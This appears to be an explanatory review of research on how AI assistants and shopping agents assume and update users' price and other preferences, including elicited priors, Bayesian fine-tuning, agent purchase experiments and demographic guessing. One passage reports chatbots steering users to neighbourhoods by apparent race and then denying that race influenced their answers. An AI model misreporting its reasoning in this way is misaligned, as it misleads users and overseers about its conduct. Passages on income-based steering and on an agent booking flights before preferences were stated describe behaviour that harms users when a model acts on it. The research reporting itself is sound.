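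Overconfidence of this kind is common. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models estimate facts about populations and give 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 at about 43% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 10%. More reasoning effort gave no consistent improvement. Renda and colleagues also found that a language model's confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy, so a designer can't reliably filter out bad estimates by keeping only the confident ones.

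Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence with conformal prediction. They took some questions with known answers, divided each error by the width of the stated interval, and calculated how much wider the intervals needed to be to contain 95% of the answers. They widened the remaining intervals by the same factor. A new service doesn't have known answers about its own users. It could borrow the factor from an older product, but the guarantee of 95% coverage holds only if the new questions resemble the old ones.

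### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

AutoElicit's 100 prompts would help if each wording produced a different error, since the errors would tend to cancel. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) show that different wordings mostly produce similar errors. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to set priors for regression problems, and compared the resulting weights with estimates from the full data. The errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, and treating the answers as independent evidence produced a narrow prior centered on the wrong values.

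Much of the shared error arose because the language models tended to give the effect of each feature on its own, while a prior needs the effect of each feature with all the others held fixed. This difference matters for any assumption about price. If expensive flights are usually nonstop and many people choose them for that reason, someone who looked at price alone would conclude that travellers barely mind high fares. Agentic-Priors tries to prevent this mistake by specifying that the time and cost are identical when it asks about trains and cars. In Zou and Liu's regression problems, however, asking for the effect with the other features held fixed didn't correct the error.

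The language models predicted the direction of an effect much better than its size. Zou and Liu tested this with three invented problems based on known formulas, such as the pressure drop in a pipe. The elicited priors had the right sign for every variable that mattered and were exactly zero for every one that didn't, but the sizes of the effects were inaccurate. Riegler and Hellton (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, likewise found that language models could identify the direction of associations, but that their more informative priors were often too confident. A language model should therefore get the basic assumption about price right, but a designer could have written that assumption by hand. The model's estimate of how much people would pay for a later departure is more useful but less reliable.

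Zou and Liu also compared the elicited priors with good conventional ones on 18 outside problems, using 20 training examples each. The elicited priors reduced prediction error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six problems and made little difference on eight. They increased error by 8.8% to 57% on the other four, although two of those used synthetic data whose descriptions didn't match how the data had been generated.

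The safest approach was to mix the elicited prior with a wide one centred on zero and let the data adjust the weight on each. In every outside test, this mixture did at most 7.5% worse than the better of the two priors, chosen in hindsight. But it can't correct for a bad prior without data, and an assistant making a new user's first booking has no data about that user.

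## What do current AI assistants assume about price, and do they revise it?

In most of the systems described so far, a language model supplied at most a starting point, and a separate learner did the updating. Someone who asks an AI assistant for a flight usually deals with the language model alone. The model's assumption about price is inside a network that users can't inspect, so researchers have to infer it from what the model recommends.

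Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with a simplified version of Lin and colleagues' flight game. In each of five rounds, a language model saw three flights and recommended one to a simulated user, who then revealed their preferred flight. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user gave each feature one of the same five possible weights and always chose the flight with the highest score. This gives 624 kinds of user (5⁴, minus the one who is indifferent to everything), and the experiment treated them all as equally common.

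With so few possibilities, a computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly. The researchers' exact model starts with a uniform prior over the 624 users. These users never choose by mistake, so the likelihood of a choice is 1 for every user who would have made it and 0 for the rest, whom the model eliminates. If somebody takes a $750 nonstop flight over a $100 flight with two stops, the model eliminates everyone who cares only about low fares. It then averages the weights of the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores best on those averages.

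After each round, the researchers tested the language models and the exact model on 100 new sets of three flights. They also had people play the assistant, and scored them on the recommendations they made during the rounds. Random guessing would score 33% in either case.

| Assistant | Released | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 37% | 40% |
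| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2024 | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2024 | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2025 | 40% | 42% |
| People acting as the assistant | – | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian model | – | 58% | 81% |

Llama 3.3 70B improved more than the other language models, but it needed five rounds to reach the accuracy that the exact model had after one. Most of the others hardly improved.

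As in the original game, two fifths of the simulated users want to pay more, so an assistant that always recommended the cheapest flight would do little better than guessing. The smaller models' scores could therefore come from following a fixed rule and ignoring the feedback.

In follow-up tests, extending the conversation to 30 rounds didn't improve Gemma 2 9B's recommendations, and neither did asking it to think step by step. Even when Gemma was given the exact model's conclusions about the user, its accuracy was still only 38%. It evidently had trouble both learning a user's preferences and acting on them.

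### The same models with real travellers

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the simulated users with 500 people, who rated their own preferences and chose from three flights in each of five rounds. The untuned language models now did well from the start, before they had seen the person choose anything, but they still didn't improve in later rounds.

The researchers attribute the strong start to people's predictable tastes. Most participants said they preferred cheaper flights, for example, so a model that assumes this will often be right about a stranger. A further test supports this explanation. When the researchers kept only the simulated users whose preferences matched those that participants had stated, Gemma 2 9B scored about 60%, compared with 37% for the full set.

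Feedback even seemed to do some harm. The researchers also scored the assistants on new flights, using each person's stated preferences to decide the right answer. The untuned Gemma was the most accurate at the start, but its accuracy fell over the rounds. For a traveller with common tastes, its initial assumptions were better than what it inferred from the traveller's choices.

This explains how an assistant can seem to understand its users without learning anything about them. If a company tests mainly on people who want cheap, short flights, an assistant that starts with good assumptions will score about as well as one that learns well from its users. Tests on the 624 artificial users distinguish the two, because no assumption about common tastes helps with those users.

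### Do the models think everyone wants the cheapest flight?

The researchers also asked two of the models directly about the user's preferences before any choices were made, with questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" They recorded the probability that each model gave to each rating. Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards ratings that meant the user preferred cheaper, shorter and earlier flights, but spread its probability over several ratings. Gemma 2 9B gave a high probability to "no preference" for most features, including price, but leaned towards a moderate preference for fewer stops.

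van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, describe the problem more strongly. In this summary for Google, two of the study's researchers write that untrained language models often fall back on simple heuristics, "like assuming everyone wants the cheapest option". The stated priors only partly support that description. Gemini's leaned towards low fares without treating them as universal, and Gemma's hardly leaned at all.

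The study's clearest example of a cheapest-flight rule comes from its 720 human participants, who acted as the assistant. The researchers noticed that participants often defaulted to the cheapest flight when they had little evidence. One user strongly preferred early departures and didn't care about price, but in the third round, 60% of the participants advising this user still recommended a $280 flight at 10 p.m. over a $370 flight at 6 a.m.

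A model's stated assumptions about its users may differ from those that guide its recommendations. The researchers calculated which flight best fit the preferences Gemma attributed to the user, and after five rounds Gemma recommended that flight only 46% of the time. Its stated assumptions could therefore be neutral on price while its recommendations still favour cheap flights. Gemma's success with ordinary travellers suggests some such leaning, although that success could also come from a preference for short or nonstop flights.

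### Teaching a model to revise its guess

Qiu and colleagues found that training could fix much of the problem. They fine-tuned three small models, which means they trained them further, on 6,240 example conversations of the task, ten for each simulated user. In one version of the examples, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, which the researchers call Bayesian teaching, the assistant was the exact model, whose early recommendations were often wrong.

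| Accuracy after five rounds | Untuned | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the exact model's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A language model learns more from the exact model's wrong guesses than from correct answers, probably because nobody can deduce the correct answer from one or two choices. A language model trained on correct answers has to imitate recommendations that depend on information it doesn't have. The exact model's guess depends only on what the user has done so far, so the language model can learn the rule that connects the two.

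The mistakes have to be informative in this way. When the researchers replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma's final accuracy was only 45%.

The training also carried over to other products. With simulated hotel guests, it raised Gemma's accuracy after five rounds from 37% to 66%. In a shopping task with real product descriptions, where users wanted things like a machine-washable shirt, accuracy rose from 54% to 73%. Training directly on the shopping task gave 84% accuracy, but a designer may not have the data to do this.

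With the 500 real people, the language models did better than the exact model they had learned from. Participants' choices matched their own stated preferences only 60% of the time. The exact model can't handle such inconsistency, because it permanently rules out a user's true preferences after one inconsistent choice. The language models learned only an approximation of its rule, which tolerated inconsistent choices better.

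The teacher's prior turned out to matter less than its updating. The researchers trained Gemma on three versions of the exact model, each with a different prior:

| Teacher's prior | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from Gemma's own stated assumptions | 51% | 71% |
| Uniform | 57% | 76% |
| The reverse of Gemma's assumptions | 50% | 66% |

All three versions scored far above the untuned model's 37%, so a student can learn to revise its guesses even from a teacher that starts with the wrong ones. The uniform prior did best, but it also matched the test users exactly. For every user who wanted fewer stops, another wanted more, which should make Gemma's own prior and its reverse about equally wrong. The five-point gap between those two suggests that Gemma learned less well from a teacher that contradicted its own assumptions.

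This test doesn't show which prior would be best for real travellers, who mostly want lower fares. Gemma's stated prior was also nearly neutral on price, so reversing it probably barely changed the teacher's assumptions about fares.

### Does a taught model hold beliefs about its user?

A taught model could learn shortcuts that produce good recommendations without representing what the user wants. In October 2026, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* examined this possibility, mainly in the Gemma 2 9B models from the earlier study. The researchers trained simple linear functions, called probes, to predict the exact model's beliefs about the user from the network's internal activity.

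The probes worked from about the middle layer of the network onwards. Their lowest error in recovering the beliefs held after four rounds (zero is a perfect match) was 0.25 in the model trained on the exact model's guesses and 0.40 in the model trained on correct answers. They recovered essentially nothing from the untuned Gemma.

A network can contain information that it never uses, so the researchers also changed the beliefs. They recorded the typical internal activity for users with a strong preference, such as one for low fares, and blended it into the network during other conversations. They checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied that it should, and stayed the same otherwise. Averaged over both kinds of case, the model trained on guesses responded correctly 77% of the time, compared with 52%, which is close to chance, for the model trained on correct answers.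 Blending in random activity of the same strength hardly affected the recommendations.

To find out how much each model used its beliefs, the researchers put the decoded beliefs into the exact model's formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the exact model's recommendations from 84% to 86% for the model trained on guesses. For the model trained on correct answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that model had learned things about the user that it wasn't using.

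These results make it reasonable to say that a taught model has a belief about whether its user wants low fares, and that this belief affects its recommendations. But a developer can't correct the belief by changing a single layer at a single position in the text. Such changes had no effect, and the changes that worked covered eight layers and more than 30 positions.

### How much shopping agents care about price

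Few assistants have had this kind of training, and many now make the purchase themselves. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 as shopping agents. Their system, ABxLab, alters web pages before they reach the agent. Each agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to add one to the cart. The agent had no information about the user's tastes.

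The table shows how much being the cheaper product raised the chance of being chosen, in percentage points. The researchers first used pairs whose prices and customer ratings both differed, then pairs with the same rating.

| Agent | Released | Ratings differ | Ratings match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 30.2 | 93.2 |
| o3 | 2025 | 15.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 33.8 | 75.1 |
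| GPT-4o | 2024 | 31.9 | 53.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 32.5 | 20.4 (not significant) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2025 | 6.4 (not significant) | −6.4 (not significant) |
| People | – | 9.4 (not significant) | Not tested |

With two products, a 93.2-point difference means Llama 4 Maverick chose the cheaper one about 97% of the time. The 9.4-point difference for people is best compared with Llama's 30.2, because the 93.2 comes from different product pairs. The human figure is imprecise and could be due to chance, since it comes from 30 people who made 50 choices each. These agents probably react to price more strongly than people, but the difference is much smaller than tenfold.

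Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, used a mock shop called ACES that displayed eight products at a time. They told the agent to use its judgement about "what would work well for a typical person", which is very close to asking for its prior about what people usually want. They randomly varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews, badges and positions on the page, then fitted the kind of choice model that economists use for shoppers.

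The score in this model falls with the logarithm of the price. The weight on the logarithm was −1.62 for Claude Sonnet 4, −1.61 for GPT-4.1 and −2.19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025. If an agent chose a product 10% of the time and its price rose by 10%, these weights imply that its share would fall to about 8.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and to about 8.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allouah and colleagues note that these reactions are broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers.

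In another test, all eight products were identical except that one was cheaper. An agent that chose at random would miss the cheaper one 87.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5, from 2024, missed a 1% discount 64% of the time and a 10% discount 33% of the time. GPT-4o, from the same year, missed them 26% and 7% of the time. The models from 2025 were mostly better. GPT-4.1 missed a 1% discount 9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 0.5% of the time. None of the 2025 models missed a 10% discount more than about 1% of the time.

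In some of these mistakes, the agent failed to notice the lower price. In others, it noticed the lower price but chose a more expensive product anyway, sometimes explaining that it had picked the "standard" price. An agent may therefore waste a little money even when it would agree that people prefer cheaper options.

### A belief about the user or a rule of thumb?

An agent that picks the cheaper product might be estimating what its user would want, or it might just be following a rule such as "if the ratings are equal, buy the cheaper one". Most shoppers will get the same products either way. The difference matters for someone with unusual tastes, because an agent can gradually revise an estimate as it gets new evidence, while a rule either applies or doesn't.

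Cherep and colleagues favour the second explanation, that agents look at ratings first and turn to price only when ratings don't settle the choice. This would explain why the effect of price grew so much once ratings matched. But an agent that always weighs both price and rating could produce the same jump. Suppose that being cheaper adds 3 to a product's score and being higher-rated adds 6. With equal ratings, a noisily rational agent picks the cheaper product 95% of the time, so price makes a difference of about 90 points. When ratings differ, the agent nearly always picks the higher-rated product whatever it costs, so price makes a difference of only about 5 points.

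A better test is whether the size of the saving matters. If a $5 saving makes an agent choose the cheaper product 97% of the time, a constant weight on each dollar implies that a $1 saving should do so only about 67% of the time. A rule of choosing the cheaper product would give the same result for both. In a separate experiment with a wider range of prices, larger differences didn't have much more effect than modest ones, which fits a rule better. But ratings also varied in that experiment, which could have hidden some of the effect of price.

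When given facts about the user, the agents also seemed to switch priorities outright instead of adjusting them. The researchers gave six of the models a one-sentence profile, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user is willing to pay more for a better product." Any preference mentioned in the profile dominated the agent's choices and largely suppressed everything else. An assistant that was updating a belief would give price more weight for someone on a tight budget, but it would have no reason to ignore quality. The agents seem to have treated whatever the profile left out as irrelevant, as Peng and colleagues' method does with features that people don't mention. This is somewhat understandable, because a one-sentence profile reads a bit like an instruction.

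ACES provides evidence for both explanations. Its agents traded price against ratings and reviews at moderate rates, as an agent with a sensible belief about typical shoppers would. But when the products were identical apart from price, the same agents almost always chose the cheapest. The fitted weight for Claude Sonnet 4 implies that if one of eight identical products were discounted by 10%, the agent would choose it only about 14% of the time, but the agent chose it every time.

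People would probably show the same gap, so it doesn't prove that there is a separate rule for ties. The randomness in a fitted choice model partly represents features the researchers didn't record, such as the wording of a product's title. Identical products have no such differences, so even a small saving can decide the choice.

The effect of position is harder to explain as a belief about the user, because a user's willingness to pay doesn't depend on where a shop displays a product. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the move was worth 17% of the price. When the researchers told the agents to ignore position and prioritise price, they became much more sensitive to price, but part of the position effect remained.

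On balance, the agents of 2024 and 2025 seem to have assumed that people like low prices without having a stable estimate of how much. Updates could also change their behaviour abruptly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the row the agent chose from most often moved from the bottom of the page to the top, and its purchases shifted substantially between products.

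### When an assumption prevents the evidence from arriving

In the flight game, users revealed the right answer after every round. A real assistant usually learns only how much the user liked the option it chose, so it has to try other options to find out whether they are better.

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, studied this with a simple game. A language model repeatedly chose among three options, which in the main tests always gave 75, 50 and 25 points. The model didn't know which was which, but could have found out by trying each option once. The researchers varied the names of the options. In one version, the model recommended clothes to a user whose tastes and climate the prompt described. The names suggested either the correct ranking or one with the best and worst options swapped.

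The table gives the share of the possible reward that each model lost in the clothing game, where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst.

| Model | Released | Random letters as names | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 2025 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2026 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

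A standard algorithm that ignores names lost 0.15. With helpful names, all three models beat it because they could skip experimenting. With misleading names, they kept recommending the clothes that should have suited the user, even though those clothes earned the lowest reward. Gemini mostly resisted misleading names in the study's other games, where it lost at most 0.27, so it may rely more on its assumptions when a task needs more knowledge of the world. The researchers ran each condition only ten times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

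The models in these games didn't exactly disregard evidence, since a model that is sure enough of its first choice will never see the reward of 75 that would show 25 to be low. Qwen and OLMo explored much more when all the rewards were negative, presumably because a loss suggests that something is wrong.

An assistant that books the lowest fare every week could get stuck in the same way. If the user accepts each ticket without complaint, the assistant has no evidence that the user would gladly have paid $40 more to leave later. Austin and colleagues found that warning the models about misleading names usually improved the results when the names were misleading, but usually made them worse when the names were helpful.

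### Models from 2026

Apart from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, all the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be considerably better at revising their assumptions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models updated poorly when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning switched on, their updates in a game of twenty questions came close to those of an exact Bayesian model. However, answers in that game are fairly direct evidence about the hidden object, whereas a choice of flight is only indirect evidence about what a traveller wants.

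Good updating also doesn't help if the assistant acts too early. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested assistants in conversations with simulated users, including travellers who revealed their preferences gradually. In runs from October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recorded a flight choice in 19 of its 67 first replies. Eleven of those flights were wrong, five were acceptable but not the best, and three were the best available. GPT-5.6 Terra recorded a choice in its first reply nine times and Kimi K3 eight times. No other model did so more than four times.

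In one of these conversations, a traveller needed to get from New York to Los Angeles. GPT-5.5 recorded a $280 Southwest flight through Houston before the traveller had stated any preference. The traveller did want a low fare, but only among American Airlines flights with one layover and access to a lounge. GPT-5.5 scored zero on the task, although 18 of the 19 models in the main comparison found the right flight in the same conversation.

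## What happens when the prior is wrong for a particular user?

A prior that suits most travellers will be wrong for some of them. The learned prior in the JetBlue example gives a probability of 0.05 to users who prefer more expensive flights. If one of these users signs up, the assistant books the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights, which is a sensible choice for a stranger but not what this user wants. How long the mistake lasts depends on how quickly the user's own choices change the assistant's estimate.

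### How many choices does it take to overturn a prior?

Suppose the user now makes a series of choices between flights that differ only in price. A user with a weight of +1 on the dearer flight picks it with probability 0.73, and a user with a weight of −1 picks it with probability 0.27. Each time the user picks the dearer flight, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that they prefer dearer flights by 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7. After n such choices,

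odds = prior odds × 2.7ⁿ

The learned prior gave 0.80 to a preference for cheaper flights, which put the starting odds at 16 to 1 against this user's actual preference. Three of the user's choices multiply the odds in favor of that preference by about 20, enough for the assistant to start booking the more expensive flight. If the prior odds were 1,000 to 1 against, the assistant would need to see seven choices before switching.

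These counts are too low because they are based on the user picking the more expensive flight every time. This user picks the cheaper one 27% of the time, and each of those picks cancels the evidence from one pick of the more expensive flight. On average, it would take six or seven bookings to overturn odds of 16 to 1 and about 15 to overturn odds of 1,000 to 1. Someone who flies three times a year would need about five years to make 15 bookings.

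Correcting a wrong prior also takes longer when something else could explain the user's choices. If the more expensive flight were always JetBlue and the cheaper one always Delta, the assistant would attribute most of the user's choices to a preference for JetBlue. The user would then have to pick the more expensive flight 11 times in a row to overturn odds of 16 to 1.

If the prior gives a preference zero probability, no evidence can change that. Choice models that force the price weight to be negative rule out a preference for higher prices in this way. If the designer allows only weights of −1 and 0, the expected weight will stay slightly below zero however many expensive tickets the user buys, so the assistant will keep booking the cheaper flight.

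Even when the prior gives some probability to what the user actually wants, the evidence corrects the prior only if the assistant's model of how people choose is roughly right. Suppose a user prefers cheaper flights but books in a hurry, so their β is 0.2 and not the 1 that the assistant assumes. This user picks the more expensive flight 45% of the time, so there is a 9% chance that they do so in all of their first three choices and the assistant draws the wrong conclusion. Later choices will probably correct that, but not if the more expensive fare always includes a checked bag and the assistant doesn't record bags. A user who wants the bag will then look more and more like someone who prefers higher fares, and more data will make the assistant more certain of that wrong conclusion.

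Qiu and colleagues made their simulated users sometimes pick the wrong flight, to test the effect of an incorrect model of how users choose. When 10% to 60% of the choices were wrong, the exact Bayesian model did worse than the Gemma model trained to imitate it, as it had with real people.

A designer can make a prior easier to overturn without weakening it much for typical users. In the earlier late-departure example, where the population average of $60 counted as much as four readings, a traveller whose four readings average $300 gets an estimate of only $180. Suppose instead that 90% of travellers come from the original distribution, which has a standard deviation of $30, and 10% come from one with the same average but a standard deviation of $150. The estimate then rises to $291, because such high readings would be almost impossible under the narrow distribution. For a traveller whose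 four readings average $100, the estimate rises only from $80 to $81.

Statisticians call a prior like this heavy-tailed because it gives more probability to extreme values. Its drawback is that flukes move the estimate more. A single reading of $300 moves it to $251, compared with $108 under the original prior, even though that reading might come from a trip that somebody else paid for.

### Users far from a language model's prior

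Qiu and colleagues also measured how accuracy varied with how unusual a user's preferences were. For each simulated user, they calculated the distance between the user's weights and the average weights under the assistant's prior, which ranged from 0 to about 2. They then used linear regression to predict accuracy after five rounds from that distance.

The untuned Gemma 2 9B lost 10.5 percentage points of accuracy for each unit of distance, a large loss for a model that did barely better than chance on average. Accuracy did not fall with distance for the exact Bayesian model (slope of +1.0) or the Gemma trained on its guesses (+1.5).

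The researchers also followed one user whose preferences were far from Gemma's prior. Gemma and the exact model both did badly at first. The exact model's estimates moved towards the user's true preferences within a few rounds, while Gemma kept giving high probability to preferences that the user's choices had contradicted.

The exact model had a uniform prior, so no user was improbable under it, and its flat slope therefore doesn't show that Bayes' rule makes a bad prior harmless. The regression also relies on Gemma's stated prior, which may not be the one Gemma uses. But the regression does show that the untuned model's errors fell mostly on particular kinds of user, a pattern that isn't visible in its average accuracy.

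### When is a wrong prior worse than none?

Reusing knowledge from one setting in another sometimes gives worse results than starting from nothing, which researchers call negative transfer. *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds* (Gong, You and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a shop that learns from detailed records of its website's visitors and applies the results to users of its mobile app, who reveal much less about themselves.

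In *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies*, Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues (2026) worked out when this kind of error does lasting damage. They studied bandit problems, where a learner sees only the reward of the option it picked, as in the earlier clothing game. The learner starts with old data from a similar problem, such as crop yields from a neighbouring field, and an allowance for how far the old averages might be from the new ones. It adds the allowance to the old averages, combines them with its own results to estimate how good each option could plausibly be, and picks the option with the highest estimate.

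In their simulations, the best of four options had an average reward of 0.60 and the second best had 0.50. The allowance was 0.05, and the learner started with 500 old observations of each option. The researchers varied only the old average for the best option.

| Old average for the best option | With the allowance | What happened over 100,000 picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.63 | The learner soon settled on the best option |
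| 0.49 | 0.54 | It still settled on the best option, with smaller losses than a learner without old data |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | It picked the second-best option almost every time |

In the middle row, the old data were wrong by more than the allowance, but the best option still looked better than the second best really was, so the learner kept trying it. In the last row, the best option looked worse than the second best really was, so the learner rarely tried it and didn't discover the mistake.

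The same thing can happen with flights. On the Thursday in the first example, American's later departure costs $120 more than the Delta flight. Suppose a user would pay up to $160 extra for it. An assistant that thinks the user might pay as much as $140 extra will book American at some point and learn from the user's reaction. An assistant that is sure the user would pay less than $110 extra will never book American, although its estimate isn't much further from the truth.

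An assistant should worry more about underestimating what a user might like than about overestimating it. If the old data make every option look better than it is, the learner tries the options and finds out how good they are.

Prevost and colleagues note that even the severe error eventually stops mattering if the amount of old data stays fixed while the learner gathers its own. A designer can apply this by giving the prior no more weight than a set number of the user's own choices. But they also show that no method can benefit from old data while keeping its guarantees for every possible size of error, so the designer has to assume some limit on how wrong the prior could be.

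Gong and colleagues suggest transferring a range for each option instead of a single estimate. The learner drops an option only if the top of its range is below the bottom of another's. An assistant that knew only that a late departure was worth between $0 and $200 to a new user would keep considering both Thursday flights. Gong and colleagues also developed a version that allows for errors in the ranges.

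### High average accuracy and the same users served badly

A prior can describe a population perfectly and still lead to constant mistakes about some of its members. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, analyses a system that is designed to serve its users' interests and has exact data on how common each taste is, but measures each person's taste with some error. The more error there is, the more the system relies on the prior, which favours the majority.

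Suppose 90% of travellers prefer cheaper flights and 10% prefer dearer ones. The assistant measures each traveller's taste on a scale where the two groups are one unit apart, and the measurement has normally distributed error. Haupt's formula then gives the share of each group that receives the right kind of flight:

| Standard deviation of the error | Prefer cheaper | Prefer dearer | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
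| 0.3 | 99% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 46% | 93% |
| 1.0 | Over 99% | 4% | 90% |

A company that looked only at the last column would see a drop from 98% to 90% and might think its assistant was still doing well, even though the assistant would now be failing almost everyone in the minority.

Haupt's more general theorem is too broad. Under it, a system will recommend the minority's option no more often than the minority's share of the population whenever the error affects both groups symmetrically. But if the assistant had a binary signal that was right 95% of the time for each group, it would do best to follow the signal, and it would recommend more expensive flights to 14% of travellers, which is more than the minority's share. Both groups would be served equally well. The harm comes from weak evidence about individuals, and Haupt shows that a minority can even fare better than the majority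 if the system measures its tastes more accurately.

Recommendation systems for entertainment show the same pattern, with popularity in place of price. In *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, Kowald (2025) took 3,000 users from each of three services (music, film and anime) and split each service's users into three equal groups by how much they liked popular items. Two standard algorithms then predicted the users' ratings or, for music, how much they would listen. With both algorithms on all three services, predictions were least accurate for the group least interested in popular items.

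The differences in accuracy were fairly small. With one of the algorithms, the average error for films was 0.80 rating points for this group and 0.72 for the group that liked popular items most. The recommendations differed more. The films recommended to the first group were on average 64% more popular than the ones its members had watched, compared with 20% for the second group. Some of the accuracy gap may be because unusual tastes are harder for any system to predict, but that wouldn't explain why the errors lean towards popular films. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) lists further research that found unequal service by language, gender and age.

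A designer can reduce this problem by replacing one bell curve with a mixture of user types, such as thrifty travellers, people who pay for comfort and people whose employers pay. A single curve fitted to all of them would be centred on an average that may describe few real travellers. With a mixture, the assistant can identify a user's type from a few choices and then use what it knows about similar people. This works only if the data contain enough choices by each type. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found that the most useful data came from very active users with unusual tastes. Giving those users more weight in training improved recommendations and reduced the bias towards popular items.

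### Guessing preferences from who the user seems to be

An assistant can also choose a different prior for each new user, based on clues about who they are. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven chatbot models about 120,000 requests for advice on universities and neighbourhoods. Some of the imaginary users stated their race, while others only hinted at it by mentioning an activity or organisation associated with a group or by writing in a dialect.

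The models recommended places with more people of the user's apparent race, even when the user had only hinted at it, although dialect alone had little effect. They also tended to deny afterwards that race had influenced their answers. In the cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied this, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were 17.1% Black, compared with an average of 12.5% for users who gave no sign of their race.

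There is a reasonable case for using such information, because at the cold start it may be the only evidence about the user. Some facts do predict what people choose, as driving licences and free travel passes did in the London travel data. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) cites earlier research in which tailoring answers to demographic groups made the answers more helpful. Leaving out identity also doesn't make the assistant neutral. Kantharuban and colleagues found that users who revealed nothing got answers close to those given to White users, so users from other groups had to say more about themselves to get advice that suited them equally well.

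The argument against guessing from a user's identity is that the guess can be wrong in several ways. The user may not belong to the group the model infers, since anyone can play basketball or like Mexican food. The model's idea of the group may be a stereotype, and even an accurate group average can be wrong for the person asking. Kantharuban and colleagues add that steering people towards neighbourhoods by race resembles the housing discrimination that American cities practised for decades. They conclude that models should use identity only when the user wants them to, and should say when they have done so.

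Income is a harder case, because it does affect how much people care about price. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles or emails of 32 invented users, who all made the same requests. Each model recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. Eight models recommended more expensive flights, health insurance and graduate programmes to wealthier users wherever the researchers had reliable data. For flights, the average price gap between wealthy and poor users was $198 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $92 for GPT-5.5.

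That gap may be reasonable, since a wealthy traveller probably would pay more for a nonstop flight. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether the more expensive recommendations were worse for the users who got them. But a large gap is much harder to defend when users ask for the cheapest flight. Even then, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A request for the cheapest flight is direct evidence of what the user wants on this trip, and it should outweigh almost any guess based on income.

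In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) tried to separate what users can afford from what models assume about them. They asked five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to pick ten restaurants from a list of 100 for users with different profiles. Customers typically spent more than twice as much at the restaurants recommended to the highest earners as at those recommended to the lowest. When every user stated the same generous budget, the gap was still $13.30 per transaction.

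Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to bias, which is plausible, particularly because a $12.10 gap also remained between the oldest and youngest users. But a budget is only an upper limit. Two people who could both spend $100 on dinner may not be equally happy to spend $40, and income is some evidence of how each would feel.

A wrong guess does more harm when it keeps the user from learning about an opportunity. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that language models recommended less prestigious universities to users they took to be poor. The reputation score of Mistral's recommendations was 41% lower for these users than for rich ones. Many top universities offer scholarships, so a model that assumes poorer students need a cheaper university may never mention a top university that would have cost them little.

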